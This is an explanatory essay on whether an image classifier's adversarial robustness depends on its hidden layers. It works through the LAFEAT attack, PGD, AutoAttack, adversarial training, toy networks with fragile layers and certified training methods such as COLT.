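# Does the adversarial robustness of an image classifier depend on its hidden layers or on the whole model?

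## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an image classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. Most classifiers have very little of it. An attacker can usually make a classifier mislabel a photograph of a panda by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists many attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

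Most attacks and defences treat the classifier as a single unit that takes in an image and outputs a class, and they treat robustness as a matter of how the class responds to changes in the image. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) objected to this in *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*. Their attack, LAFEAT, uses the internal layers of the target network, and they concluded that robustness could be contingent on those layers. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the conclusion means, and working that out requires defining some terms.

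### A classifier as a chain of layers

The classifiers in question are deep neural networks. Such a network is a sequence of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. The image is itself a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs on which researchers run most experiments in this field, an image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last layer returns one score per class (ten in CIFAR-10, among them "airplane", "ship" and "frog"). These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. For a network of N layers and an image x:

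$$f(x) = f^{(N)}(\cdots f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x))\cdots)$$

Every stage between the image and the logits is a hidden layer, or latent layer, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for a given image are its features. One can split the classifier f at any hidden layer *l*. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) write this split as f(x) = g_l(h_l(x)), where h_l is all the layers up to the split and g_l is all the layers after it.

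"Hidden" here means internal, not secret. Researchers normally test defences in the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture, every parameter and the training method, and so can compute the features at any layer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works because nobody can count on keeping the algorithm secret. Real attackers may know less. *Divided We Fall* (2025) calls white-box access unachievable in the real world, which seems too strong when anyone can download the weights of many models. Even if attackers do know less, the white-box assumption is still justified, because a defence that survives a white-box attacker also survives a less informed one, while the reverse does not follow.

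"Latent" has a second meaning in work on generative models. The section on latent-space attacks in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, deals largely with these models. An encoder turns the image into a compact code, the attacker perturbs the code, and a decoder turns it back into an image. The latent features in LAFEAT are the classifier's own, and the attack uses no decoder.

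### Adversarial images and robust accuracy

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. Roughly, tiny changes to the 3,072 pixel values of a 32×32 colour image can add up to a large change in a weighted sum if they all push the sum in the same direction.

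To make "small" precise, researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε. The usual choice on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so that an attacker may move each colour value by up to 8 steps on the ordinary scale from 0 to 255. Given an image x with correct class y, the attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ such that

$$\arg\max_k\, f(x+\delta)_k \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon,$$

with every value of x + δ still between 0 and 1. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value. The idea is to keep ε low enough that the true class of the picture stays the same, so that any change of answer counts as a mistake. This is a narrow notion of attack (an attacker with a real camera might just rotate the object), and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe robustness to such perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

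Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. What researchers do is run an attack and count the survivors. Suppose a network classifies 870 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial versions of 400 of them. Its robust accuracy is then at most 47%. It could be far lower, since a better attack might break some of the remaining 470 images, but no future attack can push the true figure up. Every robust accuracy that comes from an attack is an upper bound of this kind. (Certification methods supply lower bounds by proof, and these often fall well short of the truth.)

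### PGD, AutoAttack and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse; the common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. PGD starts at or near the original image and repeats one update:

$$x_{i+1} = P\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(f(x_i), y))\big)$$

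The gradient ∇L gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises. The attack moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction, and P then clips the result back into the budget. Take a colour value of 100 with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value climbs to 108 in four steps, and the clipping holds it there from then on. (The attack climbs, despite its name: it performs descent on the negative of the loss.)

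PGD can fail to find adversarial images even when a network has many of them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic then makes it exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial images.

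Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 deterministic defended networks. For all but one, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 network, from Pang and colleagues, kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy component and 0% against the logit-ratio component, although both attacks measured only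 its logits. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not call it the ultimate attack.

The defence that has held up best under such testing is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a problem with an attacker inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

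For each training image, PGD looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on that altered image (the outer minimum). Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The second figure is low, but it mostly reflects real robustness. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network from the same group, its accuracy fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The loss in this formula depends on the logits and the correct class, with no term for hidden-layer features, so adversarial training in this form shapes those features only through their effect on the output.

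### What Yu and colleagues claim

PGD and AutoAttack are output-only attacks, which means they compute their objectives from the final logits. Yu and colleagues call this approach "holistic". These attacks still use the hidden layers, because finding the gradient of an output loss involves working backwards from the logits through every layer to the image, but their objectives include no loss on a hidden layer. LAFEAT adds a loss on one hidden layer to the loss on the output.

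The conclusion they draw from this attack's success is sometimes about model robustness and sometimes about how to evaluate it. In the abstract they write that "model robustness could be contingent on the effective use of the defender's hidden components". In the introduction they write that "the future evaluation of model robustness could be contingent on" making effective use of those components, but in the next sentence they say that model robustness itself should no longer be viewed holistically. In the paper's conclusion they write that evaluation "cannot view the model from a holistic perspective".

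The abstract and the introduction make different claims. Robust accuracy, as defined above, depends on the network, the set of images and the budget, not on any particular attack, so a better attack can lower the measured figure without changing the robust accuracy itself. If the "effective use" in the abstract is the attacker's use, then only the measured figure can depend on it, and the introduction's wording is better. If it is the defender's use, for instance in training the hidden layers to resist attack, then the abstract contains a claim about where robustness comes from. Most of the paper is about attacks, which favours the attacker's use, though Yu and colleagues also include a small experiment on training hidden layers.

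The claim can be read as one about measurement: a reliable test of a defence must use its hidden layers, because output-only attacks miss too many adversarial images. Experiments can check this by giving both kinds of attack the same networks, budget and computing time, and comparing the resulting upper bounds. The hidden layers are useful but not necessary if attacking through them only reaches the same bound sooner, or if a better output-only attack closes the gap. Even a large gap would not show where the network's robustness comes from, since a hidden layer might only give the search a better direction.

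The causal reading is that the robustness of the output depends on particular layers. For this to be a substantive claim, some layers must matter more than others for robustness, beyond what they contribute to accuracy on ordinary images. Otherwise the claim is trivial, since a classifier will stop working if any one of its layers is replaced by noise. Testing the claim requires changing one part of the network while holding the rest as fixed as possible, then measuring whether robust accuracy at the output changes.

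Finally, "should no longer be viewed" can be a proposal about the standard for robustness, on which a defence with fragile hidden layers counts as less robust even if its outputs stay correct under attack. No attack on the output could confirm or refute this proposal, because it concerns what people ought to want from a defence. One possible reason to want stable hidden layers is that an engineer who builds another system on the early layers of a trained network inherits their features, but doesn't benefit from the robustness of the discarded output layer. An obvious objection is the rule from Carlini and colleagues that an attack breaks a defence only within its stated threat model. Under that rule, changing the hidden features does not break a defence that promised only correct answers within a budget of 8/255.

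### Fooling a layer and fooling the output

All three readings depend on the difference between changing a hidden layer's features and changing the classifier's answer. For example, suppose a network split at its 17th layer into h₁₇ and g₁₇ correctly classifies a CIFAR-10 photograph of an airplane. An attacker then alters the photograph within the budget. h₁₇ maps the altered photograph to altered features, and g₁₇ maps those features to altered logits.

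Output-space success means that the highest logit no longer belongs to "airplane". This is the event in the formula for a successful attack, and the only one that lowers robust accuracy. LAFEAT also counts only this event, so it stops and reports success when the final answer is wrong, whatever has happened at the hidden layer.

In the simplest of its several senses, feature-space success means that the attacker moves the features far from their original values or close to a chosen target, such as the features of a photograph of a frog. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) credits Sabour and colleagues with this idea and distinguishes their "feature adversaries", which imitate another image's internal representation, from "label adversaries", which only disrupt the classification. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) presents a similar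 method that follows the gradient of the distance between the current features and any target features the attacker chooses. A large distance is harder to define for features than for pixels because each layer has its own scale, and no layer has an agreed equivalent of the 8/255 used for pixels.

Yu and colleagues use a different test. They attach a small classifier, called an auxiliary head, to the hidden layer. The head averages each feature channel over the image and computes ten class scores from the averages. They train only the head and leave the network unchanged. Under this test, the attacker succeeds when the head on layer 17 outputs "ship". But the head is not part of the network. Layers 18 onwards receive the full features, including the spatial detail that the head averages away, so the network may still output "airplane".

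In one illustration, Yu and colleagues used such a head to attack the 17th layer of a network on airplane images. The features changed across the whole network, with discrepancies growing in the deeper layers, and the attack that fooled the layer also made the final outputs wrong. However, the network had no adversarial training, and almost any competent attack changes the output of an undefended network, so the example is weak evidence about defended ones.

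In the remaining sense the attacker leaves the photograph alone and edits the features directly. Kumari and colleagues look for a small change η to the features that makes the rest of the network answer wrongly:

$$\arg\max_k\, g_{17}(h_{17}(x)+\eta)_k \neq y$$

Here the network's own answer changes, as it does in an output-space success. But the attacker sets the features h₁₇(x) + η directly, and there may be no image within the budget, or no image at all, for which the first 17 layers would produce them. When Kumari and colleagues turn this into an attack, they therefore add a step that searches for an altered image whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones. The reachable features of layer 17 are those it can produce as the image varies within the budget. An output-space success exists exactly when g₁₇ misclassifies at least one of them.

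## What mathematics says about fragile layers and robust outputs

Whether an attack that alters a layer's features also changes the model's output depends on what the later layers compute from those features. Toy networks small enough to work out by hand show that a layer can be very fragile even when the network's output is perfectly robust. They also show that a layer can limit the robustness of everything after it. Finding out how often either happens in trained networks requires experiments.

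This section relies mainly on the split from the previous section, f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the layers up to the split and g is the rest. The pixels of the toy images may take any value, including negative ones.

### Robust parts and a robust whole

The standard way to limit how fast a function can change is its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. If h has the constant L_h and g has the constant L_g, then for any two images x and x′

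$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \;\leq\; L_g\,\|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\leq\; L_g L_h\,\|x-x'\|,$$

which means that L_f ≤ L_g · L_h. To get from this to robustness, measure changes by the largest change to any single number. A perturbation within the budget ε then moves each logit by at most L_f · ε. At worst the correct logit falls by that much and a rival rises by that much, so the answer is safe if the correct logit leads by more than 2 · L_f · ε. With L_h = 3, L_g = 2 and ε = 0.03, any lead above 0.36 is enough.

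A classifier is therefore robust if its parts are robust. Kumari and colleagues use the inequality to motivate making a classifier's sub-networks robust, but they concede that a robust classifier need not have robust sub-networks. This is because L_g depends on the input change that g amplifies most, and h may never produce that change.

For an extreme case, take an image with a single pixel x. Let the layer h copy the pixel into two features, and let the rest of the network compute one score, positive for "airplane" and negative for "ship":

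$$h(x) = (x,\,x), \qquad g(z) = z_1 - 3\,|z_1 - z_2|.$$

The two features are always equal, so the second term vanishes and f(x) = x. Suppose x = 1 and the budget is 0.25. The score then stays between 0.75 and 1.25 whatever the attacker does to the image, and the answer is always "airplane". Now let the attacker edit the features directly, again by at most 0.25 each. Changing (1, 1) to (0.75, 1.25) gives

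$$g(0.75,\,1.25) = 0.75 - 3 \times 0.5 = -0.75,$$

and the answer becomes "ship". No allowed image has these features, and in fact no image of any kind does, because h cannot output two different numbers. The constants here are L_h = 1, L_g = 7 and L_f = 1, so the product overstates the sensitivity of the whole network seven times over.

An edit to a layer's features can have a realistic size and still go in an impossible direction. Kumari and colleagues set their feature budget in proportion to how far adversarial images move the layer's features. In the toy network, allowed images move each feature by up to 0.25, the same budget used for the edit. If the attacker then searches for the image whose features are closest to (0.75, 1.25) in Euclidean distance, the search returns the unaltered image, x = 1.

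Real hidden layers can have many impossible directions. A convolutional layer with 160 channels on a 32 × 32 grid outputs 163,840 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The features that images can produce at such a layer therefore form a set of at most 3,072 dimensions in a space of 163,840. Ordinary training evaluates g only on that set and does not directly constrain it elsewhere. It would be a little surprising if g were well behaved outside the set.

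### Rescaling a layer

Latent fragility also depends on the scale of a layer's features. Suppose we multiply every feature by 100 and divide the next layer's weights by 100. The new parts are h′(x) = 100 · h(x) and g′(z) = g(z/100), so the network still computes the same f, with the same logits for every image. But the smallest feature edit that changes the answer is now 100 times as large, so the layer seems far more robust under a fixed feature budget. Dividing the features by 100 instead would make it seem far more fragile.

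Kumari and colleagues use a feature budget based on how far the features are observed to move. A budget like this grows with the features, so it corrects for a rescaling of the whole layer, but not for a rescaling of one channel. Suppose an image has a left pixel and a right pixel, h passes both through unchanged, and g computes the left feature plus 0.1 times the right one. At the image (1, 0) with a budget of 0.25, the worst allowed image gives a score of 0.725. Adversarial images move each feature by at most 0.25, so the feature budget is also 0.25. The worst feature edit within that budget gives 0.725 too, so the layer looks as robust as the output.

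Suppose we now multiply the right feature by 10 and cut its weight from 0.1 to 0.01, which leaves the function f unchanged. Adversarial images now move the right feature by 2.5. Kumari and colleagues' rule uses the largest change to any feature, so the budget for editing both features rises to 2.5. An attacker can then push the left feature from 1 to −1.5 and flip the answer. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone, can be rescaled this way in every channel of every layer. Results from editing features therefore depend partly on how a particular network splits its computation into layers, which matters when comparing different layers or networks.

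### A fooled head and a correct output

The auxiliary heads show that the problem remains even when the attacker can change only the image, so it doesn't depend on impossible features like those in the one-pixel network.

Suppose an airplane image has a left pixel of 1 and a right pixel of 0.1, and an attack can change each pixel by up to 0.2. Both pixels are positive for airplanes and negative for ships. The hidden layer again passes them through. The network's output depends on the sign of the left pixel, while an auxiliary head on the same layer uses the sign of the right pixel. The network and the head are equally accurate on unaltered images. Under attack, the left pixel stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so the network always outputs "airplane". The right pixel can fall to −0.1, and then the head outputs "ship".

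Every feature here is reachable, and the attacker fools the head with a real, allowed image. The output stays correct because it depends on a different part of the features. If the head and the output swapped roles, the attacker would fool the output and leave the head correct, so a robust head does not guarantee a robust output either.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) follows Ilyas and colleagues in defining useful, robust and non-robust features. A feature is useful if it correlates with the class, robust if it still does so under the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust if it is useful but not robust. The left pixel is a robust feature and the right pixel is a non-robust one. Training a head only on unaltered images does not make it favor the left pixel, because both pixels predict the class equally well in those images.

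There is a limit to how bad a layer of a robust network can be. Suppose f gives the correct answer y for every allowed version x′ of an image. At any hidden layer, apply the rest of the network to the features of x′. The result is

$$g(h(x')) = f(x'),$$

whose highest logit is y by assumption. So every layer of a robust network has at least one robust readout (a classifier that takes the layer's features as its input), namely the remaining layers themselves. The proof takes one line, but it rules out a natural way of describing fragile layers. If the output is robust, the attack cannot have destroyed the information about the class at layer 17 or at any other layer. When a head on layer 17 fails in such a network, the failure belongs to the head.

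The robust readout may be a complicated function, though. At layer 17 it includes every later layer, while the heads of Yu and colleagues only average each channel and take weighted sums. The difference is smaller near the output, because many image classifiers end with these same two operations. If a head attached just before them is not robust but the network's output is, the head must have learned poor weights, because the network's own final weights would have worked.

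### Collisions

A layer can also cause errors that no later layer can correct. Suppose an allowed change to a photograph of an airplane and an allowed change to a photograph of a ship produce identical features, h(x′) = h(u′). The later layers, g, then return the same answer for both changed photographs, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them, however deep g is and however well it is trained.

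In the two-pixel example, suppose the airplane is (1, 0.1), the ship is (−1, −0.1), and the attacker has a budget of 0.2. A classifier that uses the left pixel is robust on both images. If an added layer keeps only the right pixel, accuracy on the unaltered pair can still be perfect, since 0.1 and −0.1 have different signs. But the attacker can move either image's right pixel to 0, so the reachable features of the two images overlap and robust accuracy on the pair is at most 50%.

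The causal reading of the LAFEAT claim needs this kind of dependence. The layer lowers the robustness of the output without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. If two images collide at one layer, they have the same features at every later layer, so later layers cannot tell them apart. The upper limit that collisions place on robust accuracy can therefore only fall or stay the same from one layer to the next.

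If the reachable features of differently labelled images do not overlap, a robust g exists for those images, one that gives each reachable set the label of the image it came from. But the later layers may not compute such a function, and training may not be able to find it. Even without overlap, features can be too close together. Suppose reachable features of an airplane and a ship lie a distance d apart, and g must give a score of at least m to one and at most −m to the other. The Lipschitz constant of g must then be at least 2m/d. With m = 1 and d = 0.01 that is 200, and a function that steep is likely to be hard to learn and sensitive to small changes in the features. So the closer a layer places the features of different classes, the more it can hinder robustness.

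### The margin rule for the last layer

Feature movement says most about the output when only one linear layer remains. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the features z, with a weight vector W_k for class k. The lead of the correct class y over a rival j is (W_y − W_j) · z. If the attack shifts the features by Δ, the lead changes by (W_y − W_j) · Δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can shrink by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ · ‖Δ‖, with both lengths Euclidean. No rival can overtake as long as

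$$\|W_y - W_j\|\cdot\|\Delta\| \;<\; (W_y - W_j)\cdot z \qquad \text{for every rival } j.$$

With a lead of 1 and a weight difference of length 2, a shift shorter than 0.5 cannot flip the answer, but a longer one might. If W_y − W_j = (2, 0), the shift (−0.6, 0) changes the lead from 1 to −0.2, while the shift (0, 100) leaves it unchanged. So the distance an attack moves the features is a poor guide to whether it succeeds unless we also know the direction.

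Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) prove this rule in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* and test it on networks that other researchers had trained adversarially on one dataset. They kept each network's layers fixed and trained a new linear layer on top for a different dataset. With layers from CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and a new last layer for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70.9% on unaltered images and 42.2% under attack. Only 13.4% of the images met the condition. All of those kept their classification under attack, as the rule guarantees, but the condition is far from necessary. For at least two thirds of the images that the classifier got right under attack, the features moved further than the rule allows without changing the answer.

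Their other theorem bounds the average rise in loss under attack by the product of three things: what they call the adversarial sensitivity score, which is the largest shift in the features that an allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over the images; the size of the last layer's weights; and a constant that depends on the loss (2 for cross-entropy). In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, the score was 0.98 and the weight term was 4.4, which gives a bound of about 8.6. The measured rise was 0.74, far below the bound.

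Rescaling the features changes the sensitivity score but not its product with the weight term. Within one fixed network, the score can still be used to compare sets of images. For a network trained adversarially on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Robust accuracy with a new linear layer was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. The same layers were much less stable on some sets of images than on others, so it is not quite right to call a layer robust without naming the images.

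The weight term also matters. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in the new CIFAR-10 layer, the weight term fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46, although the features were the same. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence about robust accuracy, because shrinking all the logits by a common factor also usually reduces differences in cross-entropy, without changing any answers. Applying either theorem in practice is also limited by the attack used to search for the largest feature shift. The attack may miss it, so the resulting sensitivity score is only a lower bound on the true sensitivity and cannot serve as a proof.

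The theorems do not cover a nonlinear g, as Nern and colleagues say, and g is nonlinear at nearly every hidden layer. One way around this is to design g so that a similar rule holds. AIhub's *asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023) describes a two-class network in which a simple feature map with a known Lipschitz constant feeds a convex network. The graph of a convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so if the score is positive at some features, the tangent plane gives a distance within which it must stay positive. Dividing that distance by the feature map's Lipschitz constant gives a safe distance for the image. The guarantee covers only one of the two classes, the "sensitive" one, and requires an architecture that most classifiers do not have.

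### Features that are robust by construction

If robust features at one layer were enough, one could look for such features first and worry about classification later. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, take this approach. Under their definition, a feature F assigns a number to each of the n images in a dataset X, and it is (ε, δ) robust if

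$$\|F(X) - F(X')\| \leq \delta$$

for every dataset X′ that one can make by moving each image of X by at most ε. A constant feature would pass trivially, so they also require the squared deviations of the n values from their mean to add up to 1.

Their construction treats the images as points in a graph and joins two of them with an edge when they lie within a distance T of each other. The feature values v₁, …, v_n are the ones that minimise the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all the edges, subject to a mean of zero and squares that add up to 1. Neighbouring images thus get similar values. In the language of graph theory, v is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and the minimum is the second eigenvalue, λ₂. The main theorem states that, up to a flip of all the signs, this feature is (ε, δ) robust with

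$$\delta = 2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^- - \lambda_2^-}}.$$

The plus and minus signs refer to the same graph with the threshold T raised or lowered by 2ε, the most that the distance between two images can change. The bound is good when this hardly affects λ₂ and the gap between λ₂ and λ₃ is wide.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two clusters. Images in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, images in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and the threshold T is 6ε. The graph therefore has two separate pieces, and the feature is 1/√n on one and −1/√n on the other. After an attack, images in the same cluster are still within 6ε of each other and images in different clusters are still at least 8ε apart, so neither the pieces nor the feature changes. λ₂ is zero for both thresholds, and the theorem gives δ = 0.

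They also prove a partial converse. If any robust feature exists for a dataset, the spectral construction produces one, but only for a budget one sixth as large and with a δ that depends on the graph. They describe this result as mainly of theoretical interest, because in many practical settings it would need an extremely large dataset.

The definition of a robust feature does not use class labels. The two clusters could be photographs taken by day and by night, with airplanes and ships in both, and then the perfectly robust feature would be useless for telling airplanes from ships. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees in advance that robust features carry information about the labels, and they add that the classifier on top must be "reasonably Lipschitz" for the whole model to be robust. A robust classifier therefore needs robust features that separate the classes, and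 later layers that do not amplify any remaining change in those features when the input is perturbed.

In an experiment on 11,000 images of handwritten digits, a linear classifier on 20 such features did better than a small adversarially trained network once the perturbations were large enough. But the comparison favored the linear classifier. Gradients through the spectral features required too much computation, so Garg and colleagues made the adversarial images against the network and reused them on the linear classifier. They say a stronger attack might lower their own figures.

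### Proofs that go through the layers

Hidden layers play their most visible role in certified training, which aims to produce a network that provably gives the same answer under every allowed perturbation. Exact proofs generally take too much computation, so the usual substitute is to enclose each layer's reachable features in a larger, simpler region. In *Provable Defenses Against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter minimise the worst loss over a convex region that contains every reachable activation. Their method detects every adversarial example but may also flag some harmless inputs. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes the general procedure as going through the network layer by layer and computing a lower and an upper bound for each value.

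The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps only those two bounds. In the one-pixel network from earlier, the pixel lies in [0.75, 1.25], and so does each of the two features. The method does not track that the features are equal, so it allows their difference to range from −0.5 to 0.5 and the score from −0.75 to 1.25. The proof fails even though the network is perfectly robust, and it fails at the same impossible features, (0.75, 1.25), that the attacker chose earlier. Certifying with a box has the same problem as editing features within a box, because both allow combinations of features that no input can produce.

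A zonotope is a region that records how features vary together. In the example, it would describe both features as 1 + 0.25e, with the same unknown e between −1 and 1. Their difference is then zero, the score lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and the proof succeeds.

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, used regions like this to combine certification with adversarial training. Their method, COLT, trains the network in stages, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) detail in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. At each stage, COLT freezes the layers up to some point and computes a zonotope that contains all their reachable features. PGD then searches the zonotope for features that the remaining layers misclassify, and training adjusts those layers to classify them correctly. An extra term in the loss keeps the bounds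 at the next layer tight. COLT then freezes one more layer and repeats the process.

COLT attacks hidden features directly, much as Kumari and colleagues do, but its search region must contain every reachable feature. The output is therefore robust if a verifier can show that the later layers are correct on the whole region. A mistake in the region may concern features that no image produces, in which case it prevents certification but does not show that the output is vulnerable.

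On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best concurrent method. Balunovic and Vechev warn that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

Attacking the hidden features was apparently not essential to this result. De Palma and colleagues ran their attacks on the image alone, with a budget at least 1.6 times the target, and added a penalty on loose bounds at all layers at once. At 2/255 they verified 61.97% of images on average, with 78.19% accuracy on unaltered ones, in less than a third of COLT's training time. An attack left 66.39% standing, so the true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 61.97% and 66.39%. Their method still depends on the hidden layers, but through the bounds that the proof needs. Other methods make the mixture explicit.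 *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, includes one called MTL-IBP with the loss

$$(1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where the PGD term depends only on the logits under attack, and the interval term depends on the bounds at every layer.

A network without a certificate may still be robust. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) cites work by Salman and colleagues that suggests an inherent gap between a network's actual robustness and what a broad family of these verifiers can prove.

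### Whether fragile layers should count against a defence

Yu and colleagues observe in *LAFEAT* that the loss can be flat around an image even when the hidden features are not. The two-pixel network is an example. They propose, based on such findings, that robustness should no longer be viewed holistically. This proposal is harder to turn into a standard for judging defences, because each definition of a fragile layer gives a different standard.

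If a layer counts as fragile when small edits to its features can change the answer, two networks with identical logits for every possible image can be rated differently just because one stores a channel at a larger scale. That difference doesn't matter to someone who only uses the answers. If a layer instead counts as robust when at least one robust readout from it exists, every layer of a robust network qualifies, so this definition adds no information beyond robust accuracy.

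At the other extreme, a standard could require every accurate readout of a layer to be robust. Every defence would then fail at its input, before the first layer, because an ordinary undefended classifier is an accurate but fragile readout of the raw pixels. A standard based on auxiliary heads therefore has to fall between the two extremes, and its result will depend on which heads are allowed and how they are trained.

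The proposal makes more sense when someone needs more from the network than its predictions. An engineer who reuses trained layers under a new linear layer can use the bounds from Nern and colleagues to calculate the most the loss can rise, given how far the features move. The hidden layers also matter to a buyer who requires a proof of robustness. Interval bounds would certify the one-pixel network if it computed f(x) = x in a single step, but they cannot certify it when it is written as h followed by g, even though its robust accuracy is the same. For someone who only needs correct labels under perturbations within 8/255, a fragile layer is at most a reason to test the output more thoroughly.

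## Measurements of fragility inside trained networks

The toy networks show that a robust classifier can contain fragile layers. Kumari and colleagues looked for such layers in real, adversarially trained networks. They edited the features at one hidden layer at a time and recorded how often the network still classified the image correctly. Other researchers have instead measured how much adversarial images disturb the features at each layer. The results differ on where a network is most fragile. Feature edits do the most damage some way before the end of the network, while adversarial images usually disturb the last layers most.

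### Attacking the later layers alone

Kumari and colleagues used five datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine classes. Their adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 60.38% (CIFAR-100) and 98.4% (MNIST) of unaltered test images. In each network, they tested layers spread evenly from the input to the last layer before the logits.

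To set the feature budget at layer i, they made ordinary adversarial images and measured how far these moved the layer's features:

$$\epsilon_i \;\propto\; \underset{x\,\in\,\text{test}}{\text{mean}}\; \|h_i(x) - h_i(x^{adv})\|_\infty$$

The attack budget for layer i, ε_i, is based on the largest movement of any single feature for each image, averaged over the test set. If the largest movements for three images were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the budget would be 1.0 or some multiple of it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then perturbed the layer's features directly, within the budget ε_i. At layer 0, the input, this is the usual attack on the image.

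On every dataset, the later layers alone were less robust than the whole network. Accuracy generally fell as the split moved deeper, then rose again near the end, a trend Kumari and colleagues call "peculiar". They concluded that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks are still highly vulnerable to small perturbations.

### What the lower accuracy means

The method nearly guarantees part of this result. If an adversarial image fools the whole network, then at every layer it produces features that the remaining layers misclassify. When the feature budget is wide enough to include those features, a good attack on the features will succeed on that image too. The later layers then cannot score higher than the whole network, so only the size of the gap is informative.

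The gap consists of images on which the whole network withstands PGD but the later layers fail. If the network is truly robust on such an image, the later layers classify all its reachable features correctly, so the edit that fooled them must have produced features that no allowed image has. Otherwise, PGD missed an adversarial image. That apparently doesn't happen often with this kind of network, since AutoAttack lowered the accuracy reported for a similar CIFAR-10 network by only three percentage points. If the gap at some layer is much wider than that, most of it probably comes from unreachable features, unless the known attacks on the output all miss many of the same adversarial images.

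The edits can also be much larger than any shift an adversarial image causes in the layer, even when the budget is set from observed movements. The budget is the largest movement of any single feature, but the attack may move every feature by that amount at once. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features, and an adversarial image moves one of them by 1 and the rest by 0.1. The Euclidean length of that shift is about 10, while an edit that moves every feature by 1 has a length of 100.

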